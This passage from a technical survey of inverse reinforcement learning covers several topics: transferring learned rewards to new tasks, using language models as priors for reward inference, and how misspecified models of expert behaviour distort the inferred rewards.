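The discriminator d takes a demonstration of a task, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task would have produced that state and action. It trains on all the tasks, so it can learn to recognize whether a move belongs to the same task as a demonstration. The proximity function p estimates the agent's distance from the nearest expert state, counting each step as 0.001. With λ = 100, each step closer earns 0.1 points.

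Without discounting, the proximity terms are a form of potential shaping. They help an agent return to familiar states after it has left them, but most of the information about the goal has to come from d.

Liu and Zhang tested nine target tasks. In the maze, the agent had to reach one of four coloured balls, given 200 demonstrations of reaching each of the other three. In block stacking, it had to put a purple block on a blue one, given 200 demonstrations each of purple on green, black on blue and green on white. The other seven were robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 200 demonstrations of each of ten different tasks. Starting positions varied in every task. The table gives success rates for some of the nine.

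| Target task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best of nine alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Purple block on blue | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Sliding a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |

MPG averaged 81.2% across all nine tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the average of the best alternative on each task. This is a demanding comparison because no single alternative did best on every task. The strongest alternative overall, a form of behavioural cloning that takes a demonstration as input, averaged 40.7%. Some differences are uncertain, such as on locking a door, where MPG scored 57.6% against 52.0%, with a margin of error of 32 points over five runs.

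Liu and Zhang started the policy from behavioural cloning on the target demonstrations and kept a cloning term during training, so the success rates are a poor measure of the reward by itself. The cloning doesn't explain MPG's lead, because they did the same for nearly all the alternatives.

Liu and Zhang also state that the finished reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it develops together with the policy. The discriminator learns to reject whatever the current policy does wrong, and may give inaccurate scores to a new policy's mistakes. Here, the knowledge that carries over between tasks helps the learner build a reward for the new goal. The reward itself doesn't transfer under the definition of transfer used so far.

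### Prior knowledge from a language model

People can usually guess why someone keeps coffee away from a laptop without watching them do it in a second office. Several recent methods get this kind of common sense from a large language model.

The language model acts as a Bayesian prior. If it favours (−4, 0) over (0, −4) by nine to one, those odds will be the same after a million demonstrations at the desk, so whether the learner picks the right one depends on the prior.

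*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model takes the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the irrelevant parts and penalises the reward model if its output changes. When the reward model is a weighted sum, this penalty is proportional to the size of each irrelevant weight. If the language model marks the person as irrelevant, the pair of weights that adds up to −4 with the smallest penalty is (−4, 0).

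If the language model marks the laptop instead, the learner arrives at (0, −4), which fits equally well. Hwang and colleagues chose a penalty because deleting the inputs marked irrelevant would make every such mistake permanent. With a penalty, demonstrations can correct a wrong mark, but only if they separate the features.

Instructions can also be vague. For "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same points and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) gives an example in which "stay close" becomes "stay close to the surface of the table".

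The tests used a robot arm that delivers a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Each simulated user wanted the robot to seek, avoid or ignore each of five features, such as closeness to the laptop. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the one that ignores all five. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The preferences recombine the same five features in the same kind of scene, and the instructions name those features, so the language model's task has a clear right answer. A real user might care about something the state doesn't include.

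### New objects for an old reward

In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), the learned reward stays fixed and a language model maps new situations onto old ones. Suppose a person shows a robot how to put a paintbrush in a backpack. The language model compares this demonstration with a path the person didn't prefer and infers an intent such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters new objects, the language model labels a toothbrush a distractor but matches modelling clay to the paintbrush, so the learned reward scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush.

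The tests covered four tabletop tasks and more than 50 unseen objects, and measured how often the reward ranked the person's preferred trajectory higher in a pair. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by description, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. The last comparison is the most informative because it shows that the demonstrations contributed something beyond the language model's general knowledge.

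Some test objects were deliberately misleading, such as a broomstick, which looks like a paintbrush, and a toothbrush, whose name sounds like "paintbrush". These objects separate features that went together in training, as the office example required. GIFT made fewer mistakes on them overall than the other methods. However, the researchers supplied the objects' names, so the robot didn't have to recognise them. The goal also stayed the same between training and testing, so someone who wanted to pack reading material instead would have to give new demonstrations.

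Amin and colleagues also prove that matching objects introduces little error when the matched states are similar. But they measure this error against the score the old reward would have given the new object directly. They built GIFT because such scores can be arbitrary, so a small error is little evidence that GIFT's scores are right.

### Writing the reward as a program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the reward as Python code in *GRACE*. The model receives states from expert and random trajectories and proposes several programs. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate the two kinds of state, and the language model revises them using the cases they get wrong. If necessary, the algorithm trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's trajectories as examples of what not to reward.

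In BabyAI, a set of grid mazes with instructions such as "go to a red ball", eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce reward programs that ranked every expert state above every other state in held-out data. Policies trained with a single program for many tasks, which takes the instruction as an input, succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for training on the true reward and 31% for GAIL with 2,000 expert trajectories per task. GAIL had more data but was at a disadvantage because its reward model worked from images, while the programs read the exact type and colour of each object.

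The public BabyAI tasks may have been in the language model's training data, so Sapora and colleagues added three new ones. On one, placing an object between others, even the true reward led to success only 9% of the time, and GRACE's reward matched it. On another, opening a matching door, GRACE's reward led to 35% success, compared with 79% for the true reward, although GRACE's program also separated expert states from the rest perfectly. Perfect separation on recorded trajectories doesn't guarantee a reward that trains a good policy.

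Programs also work less well when the state is a long list of numbers. On the simulated Ant, GRACE scored up to 6,085, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 trajectories. On Humanoid, which has a much larger state, GAIL scored higher, with 6,521 to GRACE's 5,921.

The held-out trajectories came from the same tasks, so these results don't test transfer to a new goal. Code is still attractive for this purpose because, if a program has a separate function for finding a ball, a designer can replace "ball" with "key" and leave the rest unchanged. During the search, the language model built a library of such functions and reused them across tasks.

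### Checking what a reward has learned

Gui and Doshi report that TraIRL's reward for scratching correlated with the true reward at 0.86. This is more direct evidence than a high return, but the correlation depends on which states are compared. In offices where the person always sits at the laptop, the weights (−4, 0) and (0, −4) give identical rewards, so their correlation is 1. If the comparison includes only places next to either the person or the laptop, but not both, the correlation is −1.

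A better check is to separate the features, as the misleading objects did for GIFT, and see what the agent does. This works only if someone suspects which features the learner has confused.

When the learned reward is written as code, a person can spot some of these confusions by reading it, without running a test. Suppose every BabyAI demonstration contains one red ball, no other balls, and nothing else that is red. A program that rewards being next to a ball then fits the demonstrations as well as one that rewards being next to something red. The search has no evidence to separate them, but a reader can see which one it returned before the robot is given a task with a blue ball.

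## What if the expert does not behave as the method assumes?

An IRL method infers a reward from behaviour using a behavioural model, which is a rule for what an expert with a given reward would do. The usual choices are the exactly optimal expert and the two softmax models. If the model is wrong, the method still fits a reward to the behaviour, so the error ends up in the reward and carries over to new environments. For example, a method that ignores an expert's dislike of risk may infer too low a reward for the prize in a gamble. This error adds to the ambiguity that remains even when the model is right.

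Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. Any practical model will therefore be wrong to some degree.

### An impatient expert

Suppose the delivery robot's door is one move from a weak charger worth 6 and two moves from the dock, which is worth 10. The expert discounts steeply, with γ = 0.5, so the dock is worth only 5 from the door. With τ = 1, the expert stops at the charger 73% of the time.

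The learner assumes γ = 0.9 and is given the charger's value. It infers from the 73% that the dock must be worth 1 point less than the charger when valued from the door. The dock's reward x therefore satisfies 0.9x = 5, so x is about 5.6. This reward reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly.

In a new building, the dock and the charger are both one move from the door, so discounting no longer affects the choice. The robot would go to the dock under the true reward, but under the learned one it goes to the charger and loses 4 points on every trip. The error would have been worse if the expert had started further from the dock. At four moves, the learner would have valued the dock at only 1.7. If the learner saw the expert at both distances, it would infer two values for the same reward, 5.6 and 1.7, which would show that something was wrong but not what it was.

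Human impatience may not fit any single discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so a reward's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a reward t moves away has weight 1/t. Three moves before the door, the charger is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the dock 10/5 = 2, so the expert plans to go to the dock. At the door, the charger is worth 6/1 = 6 and the dock 10/2 = 5, so the expert stops at the charger. The plan requires a discount factor above 0.6, but the final choice requires one below 0.6. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises how far behaviour can identify the reward of an expert who discounts in this way.

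### Can behaviour separate goals from planning?

A learner might try to infer the behavioural model and the reward together. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

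Every reward is compatible with π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward it receives. Mindermann and Armstrong give three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | The person it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Has no preferences |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what they do |
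| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 otherwise | Always does what they like least |

Reversing both the true planner p and the true reward R also leaves the policy unchanged. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). An expert who heads for the dock may want to reach it and plan well, or want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible. Observing the expert in more buildings doesn't show which is true, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every building.

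Choosing the simplest pair is not a reliable way to find the true one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward gives π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only π and a few extra lines of code, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing the true pair adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite either.

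The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to specify the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal. The rest assumes a programming language in which the basic operations, such as reversing a reward, take little code.

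The possible loss is large. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that, for any policy an agent follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, if the agent chooses once between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2, and an agent that picks by coin toss can still lose 1 on average.

Yet people routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hope that a few modest ones would be enough for a learner too. Assuming people usually do better than chance by their own standards rules out the reversed pair and the last row of the table. Assuming they look ahead rules out the second row, and assuming their behaviour would change if their preferences did rules out the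 first. But these assumptions don't determine how far ahead people look, which was the problem with the impatient expert.

Evidence other than behaviour can also distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. If the impatient expert says that the dock is worth 10, the learner can solve 10γ = 5 for the discount factor γ.

### Which mistakes are tolerable?

In their 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate strictly define when an error in the learner's model of the expert is tolerable. The expert follows one behavioural model, while the learner assumes another and finds a reward that fits perfectly. The error is tolerable if every reward the learner could find this way has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter version requires these rewards to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. Both versions also require the learner to succeed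 when its model is correct, and its model to be able to explain anything the expert might do.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal expert | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal values | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
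| Entropy-regularised expert | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

An error that is tolerable in this sense can still prevent transfer, because the definition compares rewards in a single environment. Suppose the expert picks the worse route 10% of the time, no matter how much worse it is. On the wet floor, where the chance of slipping is 10%, the expert takes the corridor 90% of the time. A learner that assumes a softmax with τ = 1 infers that the corridor is worth log 9, or 2.2 points, more than the stairs, although the true difference is 4.19. If the other rewards are given, the learner estimates the reward for a fall as −30 instead of −50. The learned reward still favours the corridor on this floor. But if the chance of slipping drops to 4%, a robot using the learned reward takes the stairs, which are worth 0.65 points less on average than the corridor.

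Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no test with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking). An error is tolerable if the learned and true rewards are never more than ε apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no ε below 0.5 can be guaranteed, provided that actions have some effect on the next state. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. This result matters in practice because estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. The same limit applies if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong by any amount.

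The cause is the same as when a learned reward fails under a new discount factor. Large rewards that cancel under one factor don't cancel under another. Suppose the expert on the dry floor has γ = 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. One reward that fits gives 186.8 for reaching the top of the stairs, −200 for continuing to the dock, and 10 for reaching the dock through the corridor. With γ = 0.89, the short route is worth 8.8 and the corridor 7.0, which matches the expert's 1.71-point preference for the short route. With the correct factor of 0.9, the short route is worth only 6.8 and the corridor 7.29, so the robot wrongly takes the corridor.

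Small mistakes about the dynamics have a similar effect. If the learner thinks the chance of slipping is 10% when it is really 11%, and the rewards for slipping and not slipping differ by 500 points, the average reward is off by 5 points.

Skalse and Abate also consider small changes in the expert's policy. If a model's policy varies continuously with the reward, as in both softmax models, two almost identical policies can come from rewards whose distance from each other is arbitrarily close to 1. This affects even a learner with the right model, because it has to estimate the policy from a finite sample.

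### When the loss grows with the expert's mistakes

Other researchers have found more favourable results by bounding the loss directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow each expert's value to differ from that of a perfect expert by up to ε_mis, whichever reward in the permitted class is used to calculate it. With K experts, the error in fitting their behaviour rises from ε̂ to ε̂ + 2Kε_mis. The bound for transfer from two experts to any new environment becomes

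ε = (ε̂ + 4ε_mis) / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not ε_mis. Similar environments also magnify the experts' mistakes. Suppose ε_mis = 0.01 for the robot that moves between two rooms. Leaving aside η and σ, the mistakes add 0.09 to the bound if the second environment swaps the buttons, but almost 14 if its buttons keep their wiring and fail 10% of the time.

Villin and colleagues avoid this magnification by assuming that the imperfect expert is optimal for a slightly wrong reward, which must be the same in every environment. The loss is then at most a constant times the sum of the usual term, which shrinks with more data, and the expert's own largest loss in any available environment. With enough data, the learned reward therefore transfers about as well as the expert performs. An expert whose temperature differs from the assumed one fits this description, since it acts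 as if the reward were rescaled. The bound on its loss grows with the square of the relative error in the (inverse) temperature.

But the theorem covers only very small mistakes. The expert's apparent reward may differ from the true one by at most 1/R, where R grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With a horizon of 10, a temperature of 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1, R is 110 and the limit is 0.009. If the identifiable part of the reward has length 1, a temperature error of 1% is too large. The theorem also doesn't cover the impatient expert, because no single reward explains its choices at different distances from the dock.

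Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that, with continuous actions, an expert can behave almost exactly as the learner assumes and still have a reward far from the inferred one. The expert they construct deviates from the assumed model only at the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

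Their optimistic result requires each action's log-probability to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the assumed one, where c measures the curvature. This bound can be weak. For the impatient expert, if the dock is worth between 0 and 10, c is about 0.0006 and the bound is about 5,400, but the actual squared error is 20 and could not be more than 100.

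The experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds with a distant goal and a nearby waypoint, Hong and colleagues simulated experts who were too short-sighted or overestimated their control over where they moved. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually as the experts' behaviour departed from the assumed model. The researchers also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. When the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-optimal play towards how these people played, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could ruin the inference. However, each experiment inferred only a single number, so the learned reward could not contain large terms that cancelled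 each other out.

### Why these results do not conflict

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern whether any permitted reward could go wrong, and the STARC distance ignores scale. The favourable bounds measure lost value and limit the size of rewards.

The STARC distance between two rewards can be large even when choosing the wrong one loses few points. In the example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, dividing all the true and learned rewards by 20 brings them between −10 and 10. The robot still takes the wrong route and the STARC distance is still 1, but the loss falls from 1.71 points to 0.09. In another example, two rewards favour opposite routes by 0.001 points, so a noisy expert takes the stairs 50.025% of the time under one and 49.975% under the other. These rewards are as far apart as possible on the STARC scale, but choosing the wrong one loses only 0.001 points.

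A small loss in points may still matter. After the division by 20, the dock is worth only 0.5 points, so a loss of 0.09 is a sizeable share of what the robot could have earned. The favourable bounds are useful only if the error they permit is small compared with the differences in value the user cares about.

### Learning the link from examples

A learner can use examples with known rewards instead of assuming a behavioural model. Shah and others (2019) trained a network to predict a person's policy from their reward, then searched for the reward that best explained a new policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. This method needs only a few recorded trajectories, whereas Shah's needs the person's full policy.

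Each training example is a task with recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a description of the task, and another part uses this description to predict the reward in a given state. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings, so designers can include the kinds of states that a new agent will encounter. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task either. For example, someone could point at the dock, as long as the training data included similar gestures with known goals.

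Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network's predictions approach the average reward given the observed behaviour. As with the reward centroids, a policy that is optimal for this average has the highest expected return. They assume that the network is flexible enough to represent the average and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the new case.

For example, suppose half of the people who stop at the charger 73% of the time are impatient and value the dock at 10, and the other half are patient and value it at 5.6. The network learns the average, 7.8. When both places are one move away, the robot goes to the dock, which is right for the impatient people and leaves the patient ones only 0.4 points worse off.

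In simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards efficiently from many kinds of poor demonstrations. These experiments simulated the human errors and calculated the reward labels from known reward functions. For real goals that nobody can write down, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking people to label goals, rewards or preferences, or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. The training examples also have to represent the people whose goals the system will infer. A network trained only on impatient people would value the dock at 10 for everyone who stopped at the charger, including patient people who prefer the charger.
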